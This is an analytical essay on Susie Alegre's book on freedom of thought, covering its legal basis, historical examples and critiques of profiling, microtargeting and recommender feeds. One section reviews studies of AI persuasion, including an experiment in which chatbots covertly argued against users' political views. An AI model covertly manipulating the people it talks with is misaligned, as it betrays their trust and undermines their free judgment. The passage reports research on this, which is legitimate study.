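# Susie Alegre's "Freedom to Think" (2022): manipulation, profiling and the right to freedom of thought

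## The book, the right it defends and its history of attacks on the inner life

Susie Alegre's *Freedom to Think* (2022) is about the right to freedom of thought, a person's legal right to think, believe and feel what they like inside their own head. Alegre, a human rights barrister, argues that nobody may ever interfere with this right. She says that inquisitors, psychiatrists and propagandists threatened it in the past, and that companies which infer people's moods and opinions from their data threaten it now. Atlantic Books published the hardback on 7 April 2022 with the subtitle "The Long Struggle to Liberate Our Minds". The paperback of 2 March 2023 is subtitled "Protecting a Fundamental Human Right in the Digital Age", which puts the technology ahead of the history.

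Alegre comes from the Isle of Man, studied French and philosophy, and turned to law in her late twenties. She told Emma Park, editor of the *Freethinker*, that she first saw human rights law in practice during two years of conflict-resolution work in the Basque Country. She qualified in 1997, before Britain had the Human Rights Act, when it was no use for a barrister to cite human rights to the average Crown Court judge. After a couple of years practising criminal and extradition law, she moved into policy work, much of it on counter-terrorism and surveillance, for the legal charity Justice, Amnesty International, the United Nations and the European Union.

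The book began with an article Alegre read in early 2017 about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that offered to target voters according to their personalities. In Bristol Ideas' *Susie Alegre In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, she says that the article chilled her "to the bone", which years of professional work on privacy had never done. Her Facebook feed had been full of friends who were sure that Britain would not leave the European Union, and she had not campaigned. On a Carnegie Council podcast, she said that manipulation might or might not explain her complacency, but that the possibility disturbed her. She looked for legal writing on freedom of thought and found so little that she assumed she was on the wrong track. That year she published her own article in the *European Human Rights Law Review*, which already contains most of the book's legal argument. In Response-ability.tech's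 *An interview with Susie Alegre* (2022), she says she wrote the book for people outside the field, and that privacy specialists would find no huge surprises in its examples.

### An absolute right, and what it covers

Human rights lawyers use the term forum internum for the inner space of the mind, including its unexpressed thoughts, beliefs and opinions. Two articles of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights apply to it. Article 18 gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19 gives everyone freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom to hold opinions without interference. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but much the same freedoms appear in two treaties that are binding, in Articles 9 and 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Articles 18 and 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The boundary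 between a thought and an opinion is unsettled, but Alegre told Park that the question is rather academic and that an opinion is perhaps a more developed thought.

Most human rights are qualified, meaning that a state may limit them for a lawful and proportionate reason. For example, it may restrict what people say to protect national security or the rights of others. An absolute right cannot be limited for any reason, and the usual examples are the bans on torture and slavery. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, recognised freedom of thought as absolute too. Its comment on Article 18 allows no limitations on it, even in a public emergency, and adds that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. A later UN comment, on Article 19, treats the holding of opinions in the same way. The case for an absolute right to opinion is less clear under the European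 Convention, because Article 10 lists permitted restrictions on "these freedoms", and the freedom to hold opinions is one of them.

When a judge finds an interference with a qualified right, they must then ask whether the law allowed it, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it went further than necessary. An absolute right allows no such justification, so the case depends on what counts as an interference, and this is where the law is least developed. In her 2017 article *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, Alegre suspects that the right's absolute status is the reason. Lawyers developed detailed rules for privacy and expression because they had to decide when a state could limit them, but they neglected freedom of thought because no state was allowed to limit it.

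To fill the gap she uses a test with three elements:

- the right to keep one's thoughts and opinions private;
- the right not to have them manipulated;
- the right not to be penalised for them.

She takes these from a 2006 commentary on the European Convention by the Dutch scholar Ben Vermeulen, not from the text of a treaty or judgment. When Alegre wrote in 2017, the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled directly on freedom of thought, as opposed to religion, conscience or belief. The old European Commission of Human Rights had come closest, accepting in *Salonen v Finland* that parents' wish to give their child a particular name fell within the concept of thought. Alegre reasons that if this counts, her choice of socks or her feelings about Monday mornings might too. She admits that it is unclear what a state would have to do to protect either.

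In the policy brief *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, Alegre (2021) stresses that states must do more than leave minds alone. They also have a positive obligation to protect people's rights from others, without which the right to freedom of thought would have little bearing on private companies. But she told Response-ability.tech that many of the practices in the book would not necessarily violate the right in the strict legal sense. She wanted to show where they were leading and ask where the limit should lie.

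### What the drafters wanted

Alegre finds support for the right in how the Declaration came about. She told Bristol Ideas that delegates from very different traditions reached a common idea. The Lebanese delegate believed freedom of thought concerned something like the soul. The Soviet delegate wanted the martyrs of science to have the same standing as the martyrs of religion, and the Chinese delegate thought inner freedom was what let people connect with each other.

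The records broadly support her account, though they are messier. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024), who examined the drafting papers in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, credits the idea of including the right to Charles Malik, the Lebanese philosopher who sat on the Commission on Human Rights. Malik feared that a declaration about material needs would neglect what gives a person worth. Early drafts still omitted thought, with one provision on conscience and belief and another on opinion. René Cassin of France supported Malik and called freedom of thought "the basis and the origin of all other rights". Yet a later Lebanese amendment dropped the word "thought". The Soviet delegate objected, arguing that science deserved protection on the same terms as religion and that atheists had rights too. The Chinese delegate drew on the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly humaneness, and on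 the plurality of minds.

The Soviet amendment, Yildirim-Vranckaert notes, would have made freedom of thought and worship a qualified right, guaranteed only within the laws of the country and public morality. According to the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), the record of the committee session of 9 November, delegates rejected the amendment's opening words by 23 votes to 9. They then adopted the first phrase of the existing text by 44 votes to none, with one abstention from Cuba, whose delegate thought that people could read the phrase as meaningless. The Soviet delegate, Pavlov, voted for the article as a whole because it mentioned thought and so guaranteed "the position of science".

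The United Kingdom had proposed putting thought and communication into a single provision, and at the November session its delegate, Mrs Corbet, opposed separating opinion from expression because she thought the two were inalterably linked. The British also argued that interference could begin before anyone had formed an opinion, since a totalitarian government could decide what people came to think by restricting what they could read and hear. Of the delegates' arguments, this is the closest to Alegre's worry about personalised news feeds. A day later, Lebanon's delegate, Azkoul, made a related objection to a Soviet proposal on what became Article 19. The United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Ninth Meeting* (1948) records his warning that the proposal would make an inalienable right depend on whether its use served approved ends, in this case peace and international co-operation.

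None of the delegates defined "thought" or said when influence becomes interference, and Yildirim-Vranckaert concludes that the drafting history cannot settle today's cases. Alegre answers this problem with an example from her home island, the Isle of Man. Courts there still sentenced young men to birching in the 1970s, a punishment that few people in Europe would have questioned when states drafted the European Convention, but in 1978 the European Court held that it was degrading. Alegre told the Carnegie Council podcast that judges read the Convention as a "living instrument", so what matters is what its concepts mean now. This is a sound account of how the Court works, but it also means that the views of the 1948 delegates can give the right some authority without defining its limits.

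### Socrates and Zera Yacob

The historical half of the book argues against the long-held belief that freedom of thought needed no protection because nobody could get inside another person's head. Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court expressed that belief in 1942, when he wrote that even the most tyrannical government was "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Alegre quotes the line as the Court's, but it comes from Murphy's dissent.

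Alegre's history starts with Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BC for corrupting the young and for impiety. She calls these thought crimes and described him to Bristol Ideas as an "ancient influencer" whose execution may be why people still discuss him. She acknowledges that some see him as an enemy of Athenian democracy; two of his associates, Critias and Alcibiades, had done it great harm. The trial is an imperfect example of an attack on the forum internum, because Socrates argued in public for decades and the jury punished him at least partly for what he taught, which modern law would treat as expression.

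Alegre also includes a less familiar thinker, Zera Yacob. In the story she retells, he was a seventeenth-century Ethiopian who hid in a cave for two years to escape religious persecution and emerged with a philosophy of reason and equality. She told Bristol Ideas that his ideas, particularly on the equality of women, went far beyond those of later Enlightenment thinkers. She had studied philosophy for four years without being introduced to any Ethiopian philosophers or, as far as she remembers, any women, and she wanted to look beyond Europe in the book.

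Scholars have disputed for a century whether he wrote the treatise that bears his name, the *Hatata* or "Inquiry". Giusto da Urbino, an Italian missionary in Ethiopia, brought it to European notice in the 1850s by sending it to a collector in Paris. In 1920 the Italian orientalist Carlo Conti Rossini argued that Giusto had written it himself. Claude Sumner, a philosopher who taught in Addis Ababa, defended its authenticity at length in the 1970s, and Getatchew Haile, a leading scholar of Ethiopian manuscripts, came to agree after early doubts. The French historian Anaïs Wion has since revived the case for forgery. The unresolved dispute matters here because Alegre's point depends on the date. If the text is genuine, an Ethiopian reached these conclusions before most of the European Enlightenment, but if Giusto wrote it, they came from a nineteenth-century European who could draw on Enlightenment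 ideas. Her broader claim, that freedom of thought is not a European possession, has much firmer support in the speeches of Malik and his Chinese colleague.

### Witch trials

The witch trials are the most important episode in Alegre's argument, and she returns to them in almost every interview. A witch-finder arrives in a village, sees a woman with a wart and a black cat, and concludes that she is a witch. The woman may never have had what Alegre, talking to Park, calls a "witchy thought", but she will probably die anyway. A person can therefore suffer for her supposed thoughts even when the accuser is completely wrong about them. This is why Alegre thinks a company that sells guesses about people's personalities cannot defend itself by saying that its guesses are poor. She adds that the drafters of the human rights treaties understood that inferences could engage the right to freedom of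 thought. The Human Rights Committee's rule against compelling people to reveal their thoughts does not by itself cover inferences.

Some of the details are imprecise. The self-styled Witchfinder General, Matthew Hopkins, worked in eastern England in the 1640s, not in a Scottish village, and English courts hanged witches rather than burning them. In the Response-ability.tech interview, Alegre puts the number of victims worldwide at "thousands or millions", a range too wide to be of much use. Historians usually estimate 40,000 to 60,000 executions in early modern Europe. Her statement that courts convicted people for nothing they had done is a more serious problem. Accusers normally alleged deeds, such as killing a child or making a cow sick. The deeds were imaginary, but the judges believed they were punishing acts. The trials are therefore good evidence of the danger of inferring guilt from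 outward signs, but weaker evidence of punishment for thoughts alone.

The witch trials also connect freedom of thought to the ban on torture. Alegre looked at trials in northern Spain where suspects confessed under torture to being witches, and she told Bristol Ideas that this is the classic example of why torture does not work. But she does not want the argument to depend on whether it works. People sometimes ask her whether the state might enter a terrorist's mind to save lives. She answers that such questions miss what the bans on torture and on violating freedom of thought both exist to protect, which is a person's humanity.

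### Voltaire and Mill

Voltaire faced censorship by law, the more familiar kind. The French authorities put him in the Bastille in 1717 for satirical verses, and in 1734 the Paris *parlement* ordered the burning of his *Philosophical Letters*. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society can also stifle thought without using the law. According to Park, Alegre reads Mill as saying that Victorian prudery inhibited freedom of thought more than France's laws against criticising the government did. Mill himself was more guarded, writing that in England the yoke of opinion is "perhaps heavier", and that of law lighter, than in most of Europe.

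Malik shared this worry, and in 1947 he told his fellow drafters that pressure from a state, a religion or a race was reprehensible if it demanded a person's automatic consent. For Alegre, Mill's point means that governments are not the only threat to freedom of thought, and she needs this if the right is to apply to social media. But social pressure is hard to fit into an absolute right. No state could forbid neighbours to disapprove of one another, and Mill did not propose that states should try.

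### Doctors and the mind

In the early nineteenth century, phrenologists claimed to read character from the bumps of the skull. Like witch-finders, they took an outward sign as proof of an inner state, but they also had the prestige of science. Lobotomy went further and altered the mind by cutting connections in the brain. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949, the year after the Universal Declaration.

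Alegre is angriest about the case of Ewen Cameron, a Scottish psychiatrist who worked in Montreal in the 1950s and 1960s. People came to his hospital with depression, postnatal depression or anxiety. Cameron tried to erase what was in their minds and replace it, and many described lifelong damage. Speaking to Response-ability.tech, Alegre mentions sleep deprivation and white noise. His best-known methods were weeks of drugged sleep, intensive electroshock and recorded messages played repeatedly. Alegre is shocked that his patients were ordinary people looking for help, not spies or suspects.

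From 1957 the CIA funded only part of Cameron's work, through a front organisation under its mind-control programme MKUltra. Cameron had already begun the work by then, and it is uncertain whether he knew where the money came from. Alegre also links this research to the interrogation of terrorist suspects after 2001. That link is harder to establish, because the CIA took those techniques largely from a military course that trained American personnel to resist torture.

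Cameron's treatment of his patients is probably the book's least disputable example of interference, because he set out to destroy what was in their minds and had the means to do it. The European drafters had feared something similar from the police. Their rapporteur, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, wrote of methods that "rob the suspected or accused person of control of his intellectual faculties", in a passage that Yildirim-Vranckaert quotes.

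### From war propaganda to cigarettes

Commercial persuasion is much milder, and to cover it Alegre's argument has to move from force to influence. She told Bristol Ideas that advertising grew out of wartime and colonial propaganda, as private firms took over techniques that governments had developed. Her example is the American Tobacco Company's campaign of the late 1920s to sell Lucky Strike cigarettes to women as "torches of freedom". Edward Bernays, the publicist behind it, was a nephew of Sigmund Freud and had worked for the US government's propaganda office in the First World War. Alegre enjoys the irony that the campaign used the language of women's liberation to sell a deadly product.

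It is unclear how well the campaign worked. Yildirim-Vranckaert credits it with a rise in women's cigarette consumption from 5 per cent to 33.3 per cent between 1923 and 1965. But the rise began six years before Bernays staged his march of smoking women in 1929 and continued for decades, so it cannot measure what he achieved. Yildirim-Vranckaert also cites a 2015 article by the historian Vanessa Murphree that has the word "myths" in its title. Alegre's legal point could hold even if Bernays exaggerated his success, because she objects to the attempt as well as the result. That would not settle whether an advertisement aimed at women in general interferes with anybody's freedom of thought. Alegre told Park that the line between legitimate influence and unlawful manipulation always depends on the facts of the case.

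### Orwell and Huxley

Alegre started work on the book in early 2020 and went into the first Covid lockdown reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. She told Bristol Ideas she was struck that Winston Smith commits his crime when he buys a notebook and writes in it away from the telescreen that watches him, almost regardless of what he writes. She uses George Orwell's novel to illustrate a state that treats privacy itself as suspicious, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) to illustrate the opposite method, control through pleasure. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley predicted that commercial distraction would replace violent repression.

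Alegre thinks that both men were right and that the two kinds of control reinforce each other. In her view, governments that wanted security after the attacks of September 2001 let consumer manipulation thrive, and respect for human rights declined over the same years. In the interview she offers this as an observation, without evidence. She also refers to two stories by Philip K. Dick. In "The Hood Maker" (1955) people need a covering to keep others from reading their minds, and in "The Minority Report" (1956) the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. She complained to Park that engineers have treated such books almost as a template.

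## Why Alegre says profiling, feeds and targeted adverts threaten free thought

Alegre's argument about technology starts with the data people leave behind when they shop, scroll or carry a phone. Companies use this data for profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, moods or views from it. A seller or a political campaign can use the profile to choose a message that might move that person, and a lender, an employer or a police force can use it to turn the person away. This is how her three elements fit together. She told Park that whoever knows what you are thinking, or believes they know, can manipulate you more easily and can also penalise you for it.

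Alegre doubts that people can escape profiling by being careful. Many patients can now see a doctor only through an online system, and she told Bristol Ideas that someone who must accept the terms to get health care has not freely consented. She thinks that going completely offline probably puts a person in a separate profile. She also does not assume that profiles are accurate. She once ran her Twitter data through Apply Magic Sauce, a website that shows people what their data suggests about them, and it classified her as a man in his thirties. She told the Carnegie Council podcast that she was quite thrilled, but that the mistake made her realise what assumptions others make about her and how they might use them.

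### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with the company. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected the data through a personality quiz that also gathered information about each participant's friends. The company offered behavioural microtargeting, the practice of sending people different messages according to their inferred personality or weaknesses. Alegre gives the example of an insurer that reassures a neurotic customer about their worries and approaches a confident customer differently.

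On the Carnegie Council podcast, Alegre applied her three elements to this service. The company was selling insight into voters' inner characters, which breaches the privacy of their thoughts. It proposed to use that insight to press their psychological buttons, which is manipulation. The outcome might also penalise them later, for example if the winner weakened human rights protections. This last step is the weakest, because an election result affects everyone, whatever they thought.

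Her point about turnout is stronger. She thinks such a campaign only has to find people who are likely to vote against it and keep them at home, by distracting them with cat videos or making them miserable, depending on their personality. She does not think it would turn a Remainer into a Leaver. The people kept at home would lose their say because of how somebody expected them to vote. Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that the Trump campaign's 2016 database, which Cambridge Analytica staff had worked on, put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". Brad Parscale, who ran the campaign's digital operation, had denied targeting African Americans. Nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of an advert.

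Alegre also insists that it makes no difference who benefits. She thinks Barack Obama's campaign was probably the first big one to use such techniques, and that if they are wrong, nobody should use them. This follows from calling the right absolute, but the two campaigns differed somewhat. Obama's analysts mainly scored voters on how likely they were to support him, turn out or change their minds, and made no great claims about reading personality. Almost every modern campaign keeps scores like these. If they also count as inferences about the forum internum, Alegre's objection covers far more than Cambridge Analytica.

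Cambridge Analytica's powers were probably modest. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. She thought its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data than for those in it, and some of its own staff doubted them. She also found that it had played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party. So Cambridge Analytica is very unlikely to have made Alegre complacent about the referendum, although other firms ran targeted adverts for the Leave side.

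### The advert auction, the tent and the casino

Political campaigns are a small part of the market for surveillance advertising, which tracks and profiles people to target them individually. Advertisers buy much of it through real-time bidding, an automated auction that runs while a web page loads. The website sends out a description of the visitor, which can include their location, device and likely interests, and companies receive this data even if they lose the auction. Advertisers' software estimates what the visitor is worth and bids, and the winner's advert appears on the page.

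According to Prospect magazine's review of the book, there are 164 of these auctions a day for each person. Alegre told Park about a 2023 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which said data about judges, politicians and military personnel was on sale to China and Russia. Her main concern, though, is what the winning bidder does. If the profile suggests that someone is up late, tired or anxious, that can affect the price of their attention, what the advertiser offers them and how it pitches the offer.

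Alegre uses the example of a visitor to a camping website to explain which targeting she objects to. She accepts contextual advertising, in which an advertiser sells the visitor a tent because of the page she is viewing. But if another advertiser works out that she is looking at campsites because she feels hemmed in and depressed, and offers her online gambling, Alegre calls this a violation of freedom of thought. She objects both to extracting what the visitor is feeling and to using that feeling to manipulate her.

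The example is persuasive partly because gambling can do so much harm. If the same inference produced an advert for a counselling service, half of the violation would remain on Alegre's account, because the firm would still have worked out that the visitor was depressed, and an absolute right has no exception for good intentions. Context is also harder to separate from profile than it looks. In the version she gave Response-ability.tech, the person is scrolling through a miserable feed at three in the morning. A gambling company could advertise to everyone at that hour, as on late-night television, and reach many of the same people without knowing anything about them. That might well deserve a ban, but it is hard to see how the company would have read anyone's thoughts.

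Alegre also cites a 2021 report by the campaign group Reset Australia, according to Hough's *Technology or freedom of thought?*, a review that quotes the book at length. The group was able to buy Facebook advertising slots aimed at teenagers identified as vulnerable to extreme weight loss, gambling, or online dating with wealthy older men.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

A recommender algorithm is software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed. Alegre is more concerned with this selection than with what people post. She told Park that a man in a pub who thinks the earth is flat does little harm, but a platform can identify people who are susceptible to conspiracy theories and show them more such material.

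Alegre's main evidence that a feed can change someone's state of mind is an experiment Facebook published in 2014. She told Bristol Ideas that it involved tens of thousands of people, and Prospect reported 700,000 users over two weeks. The paper itself, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), reported 689,003 users over one week, from 11 to 18 January 2012.

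Facebook's software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It then hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users, and some of their negative posts from another. The chance of hiding any post ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the user. For control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers removed posts but did not add any, although Alegre describes the experiment as tilting feeds towards negative or positive content.

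When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by 0.07 points and raised positive ones by 0.06. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Alegre says that people ended the day "clearly feeling worse", but the experiment can't support that claim because the researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt.

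Kramer and his colleagues anticipated the objection that their effects were small, and argued that small effects matter on a site as big as Facebook. They calculated that in early 2013 even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is a good argument in public health but less useful in human rights law, where a person has to show that their own mind was interfered with, because nobody could detect an effect this small in a single user.

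Alegre's complaint that nobody asked the users is better supported. Facebook relied on the data policy that people accept when they open an account. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out, although Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research.

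### Reading faces

Alegre's most alarming evidence about inference comes from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford. In 2017 he and Yilun Wang published a study of sexual orientation that used 35,326 photographs from an American dating website. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) gives the study's accuracy as 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. The figure for men means that, when shown one gay man and one straight man, the software picked the gay man 81 per cent of the time. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder, because most of the crowd is straight. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, a program that correctly labels 80 per cent of gay men and 80 per cent of straight men would pick out 40 gay men and 190 straight ones.

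Alegre says it hardly matters whether the research works, because a government that punishes homosexuality might use the program anyway. The 190 straight men would then be in the same position as the woman with the wart and the black cat.

The later study of politics, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), was much larger and used photographs of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Existing software turned each face into 2,048 numbers, and a statistical model compared them with those of known liberals and conservatives. The model correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72 per cent of pairs, against about 55 per cent for human judges. Its accuracy fell only to 69 per cent when the two people had the same age, gender and ethnicity.

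Alegre imagines officials scanning voters' faces at a polling station and finding fault with the identity papers of those likely to vote the wrong way. Kosinski's test was easier because he left out centrists, libertarians and people who did not know their politics, who together made up about half of the dating site's users. The way people present themselves in photos may also help the software. For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), Kosinski and others photographed 591 people in a laboratory under standard conditions. The correlation between the software's predictions and people's politics was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Human raters did almost as well.

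Critics think much of the signal comes from how people present themselves. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* points out that the average straight woman in the 2017 photographs seems to be wearing eyeshadow. Andrews and colleagues compare this kind of research to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, and object to treating accurate predictions as evidence of a biological cause. In a note to *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang answer that two other teams have replicated the result. A replication can confirm that the predictions work without showing why. The cause doesn't matter for Alegre's purposes, and Kosinski agrees that it makes relatively little difference to privacy.

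Kosinski and Alegre disagree about whether anyone should do the research. Kosinski presents it as a warning and used existing software to avoid building a new tool for invading privacy. Alegre answers that this still opens Pandora's box, and that no ethics board would let researchers test torture techniques to see whether they work. The comparison is weak, since torture injures the people in the experiment, but she has a point about consent. The Facebook users in the 2021 study had volunteered their data for research, whereas a dating website handed over the other 977,777 profiles.

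### Brain tests, classrooms and risk scores

Inferences about what someone is thinking can sometimes lead to prison. In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé. According to Prospect, investigators had put 32 sensors on her head and played her statements about the murder while she sat in silence. The test supposedly distinguishes a memory of taking part in an event from knowledge of it. Alegre told the Carnegie Council that she thought this was the first conviction based entirely on neuroimaging, and that a court later overturned it. Prospect mentions circumstantial evidence as well. Of all Alegre's modern examples, this one best fits the right to freedom of thought, because the state tried to read Sharma's memories without her speaking and then punished her for what it claimed to have found.

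Emotion recognition, technology that is supposed to infer feelings from faces, voices or bodily signals, is spreading in less dramatic settings. Prospect describes headbands, made by the American company BrainCo, that monitored the concentration of 10,000 Chinese pupils aged 10 to 17. Lights on the headbands showed the teacher which pupils were losing concentration. In Mexico, cameras in an electronic billboard let political strategists study the reactions of people reading their campaign messages. Alegre also mentions shops that look for customers who seem to be thinking about stealing, automated job interviews, and a company whose meeting rooms opened only to people who smiled.

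When Park asked how well the technology works, Alegre said that it was difficult to know. Psychologists have good reasons for doubt, because people often scowl when they are not angry and often do not scowl when they are. Alegre replies that people under observation learn to keep a contented look on their faces, and may end up afraid to think anything that would spoil it. This is plausible even if the machine is wrong, as long as people believe it might be right.

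Credit and policing scores fit her argument less well. She objects that lenders can treat someone as risky without direct evidence, and that predictive policing produces "automated bias served cold at scale", a phrase Hough quotes from the book. These can be serious injustices, but a lender mostly wants to know whether a borrower will repay and doesn't much care what the borrower thinks. Laws on discrimination and data protection seem to describe the wrong more accurately than freedom of thought does.

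### Whether targeting and feeds change minds

A well-known experiment supports Alegre's worry about personalised persuasion. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science* cites it as evidence that psychological targeting can affect what people buy. Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues (2017) showed women on Facebook beauty adverts designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women whose advert matched their inferred personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy as those whose advert did not. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to only 390 purchases. Critics also noted that Facebook's software influences who sees which advert, so the groups may have differed from the start.

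Political experiments have found much smaller gains from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information about the person increased their persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Argyle (2025) also found no evidence that microtargeted AI messages worked much better than a single generic one.

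AI is nevertheless very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Its advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. In most such experiments, though, the chatbot argues openly, and Alegre is more worried about influence people do not notice.

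Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

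This counts against the idea that hidden influence is especially powerful, but it does not quite test Alegre's scenario. The chatbot argued about one policy, only when the topic arose, and did not try to make anyone too miserable to vote. A 1-point shift across the whole electorate could also decide a very close election. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked outside experiments for persuasion on the scale that laboratory results would suggest, and found no evidence of it.

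The results for feeds are more mixed, and some support Alegre. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in their political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter. Within ten days this shifted feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale and affected how angry and sad people felt. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that users who switched from a chronological feed to X's own algorithm for seven weeks became more conservative on several current issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. These last two experiments are much better evidence for Alegre than Facebook's 2012 experiment, because they measured opinions and feelings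 directly.

### Snake oil and subliminal advertising

Alegre does not want her case to rest on these numbers. She told Bristol Ideas that Cambridge Analytica's offer to understand millions of minds and manipulate them to affect an election should be illegal "regardless of whether that was snake oil".

Alegre's precedent is the ban in European broadcasting rules on subliminal advertising, which shows images too briefly for viewers to notice. James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed in 1957 that it had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola in a cinema, but later admitted that he had too little data to support this. Alegre told Park that Europeans had seen Nazi propaganda and recognised that such a technique could not be acceptable, even though nobody has proved that it works.

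The precedent of subliminal advertising shows that legislators can ban a form of manipulation without waiting for proof. But subliminal advertising was easy to ban because it is simple to define and hardly anyone had an honest use for it. Profiling has no clear boundary with ordinary marketing and campaigning. Legislators also ban many things as a precaution without deciding that they violate an absolute right.

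Of the three elements, the snake-oil reply works best for penalties, because someone can lose a job or their freedom over a false inference. It also has some force for privacy, at least when the inference is correct, since a company that learns a person's secret fears has intruded even if its adverts then fail. It is weakest for manipulation. Torture that produces no information is still torture because it hurts, but it is difficult to say what an advert interfered with if it left someone's thoughts unchanged. The law could still punish the attempt, as it does with many crimes, but Alegre would need to argue for that separately.

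Alegre seems to recognise some of this, since she concedes that many of the book's examples may not be strict legal violations. But in the same Response-ability.tech interview she said that surveillance advertising violates freedom of thought "whether or not it works in practice". There is a strong case that Sharma's brain test is a violation and a reasonable case that the gambling advert is, but probably no case that a supermarket's guess about a customer's character is. For cases in between, Hough quotes the book's rule of thumb that "if it feels wrong, it probably is". That may be good advice for a campaigner, but a judge would need something more exact. Judges also have a strong reason to define interference narrowly, because interference with an absolute right can never be justified.

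## What Alegre wants banned and what the law has done since

Alegre wants governments to ban surveillance advertising, emotion recognition and the microtargeting of voters. She also wants limits on research that infers people's sexuality or politics from their faces. When Reynolds asked on *"The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast* what she would wish for, Alegre chose the advertising ban because advertising drives so much of the technology designed to get inside people's heads. She expects technology would develop differently without surveillance advertising.

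Gibson's hostile review, *Freedom's struggle ends in big-tech hell* (2022), adds brain-reading machines to the list of things Alegre wants banned. Alegre's policy papers are more cautious. *Freedom of Thought* (2024), which she wrote with Aaron Shull for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, mentions brain implants that helped a paralysed man to walk. It calls for a clear line between influence and manipulation but does not propose outlawing the devices. Alegre refuses to have a voice assistant such as Alexa at home, but she does not call for a ban on them in her interviews or policy papers.

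### Why bans and not better data rules

European data protection law mostly regulates how companies handle data. A company needs a legal basis for using data, must explain what it does with it, and must take extra care with sensitive data such as health records. Alegre told Response-ability.tech that this approach manages practices that already exist. Treating freedom of thought as an absolute right lets her start with the purpose of using data and ask which uses would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. On this view, a company could never use data to "interpret someone's feelings and manipulate them for advertising", however carefully it stored the data.

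Consent would not justify the practice either. CIGI quotes the book's line that "we cannot sell our absolute rights", just as nobody can lawfully sell themselves into slavery. The report does allow that free and informed consent can sometimes mean there was no interference, though consent is irrelevant once a practice clearly violates the right. This exception would presumably cover a patient who chooses an implant in order to type.

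A ban based on purpose could be hard to enforce. Advertising software typically learns which adverts work on which people. It could learn to show gambling adverts to miserable people without anyone labelling them as miserable, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had inferred their feelings. Banning all adverts chosen from tracking data would solve that problem, but it would also stop a shop from advertising running shoes to people who bought running shorts.

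Alegre told Park that individual precautions "will not change the fundamental problem", though people can use a search engine that collects less data or switch their phone off at home. She herself uses an app to block other apps when she needs to concentrate. Her main advice, which she gave to Bristol Ideas, is to donate to a human rights organisation, because such groups hold governments to account and get laws changed.

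### "Ethics with teeth"

Alegre thinks the many codes of AI ethics published by technology companies and international bodies have been partly a distraction. She respects many of the ethicists, but she told the Carnegie Council podcast that companies can use ethics to suggest that no law applies to them. Her alternative is human rights law, which she calls "ethics with teeth". It grew out of the same moral ideas, but courts can enforce it.

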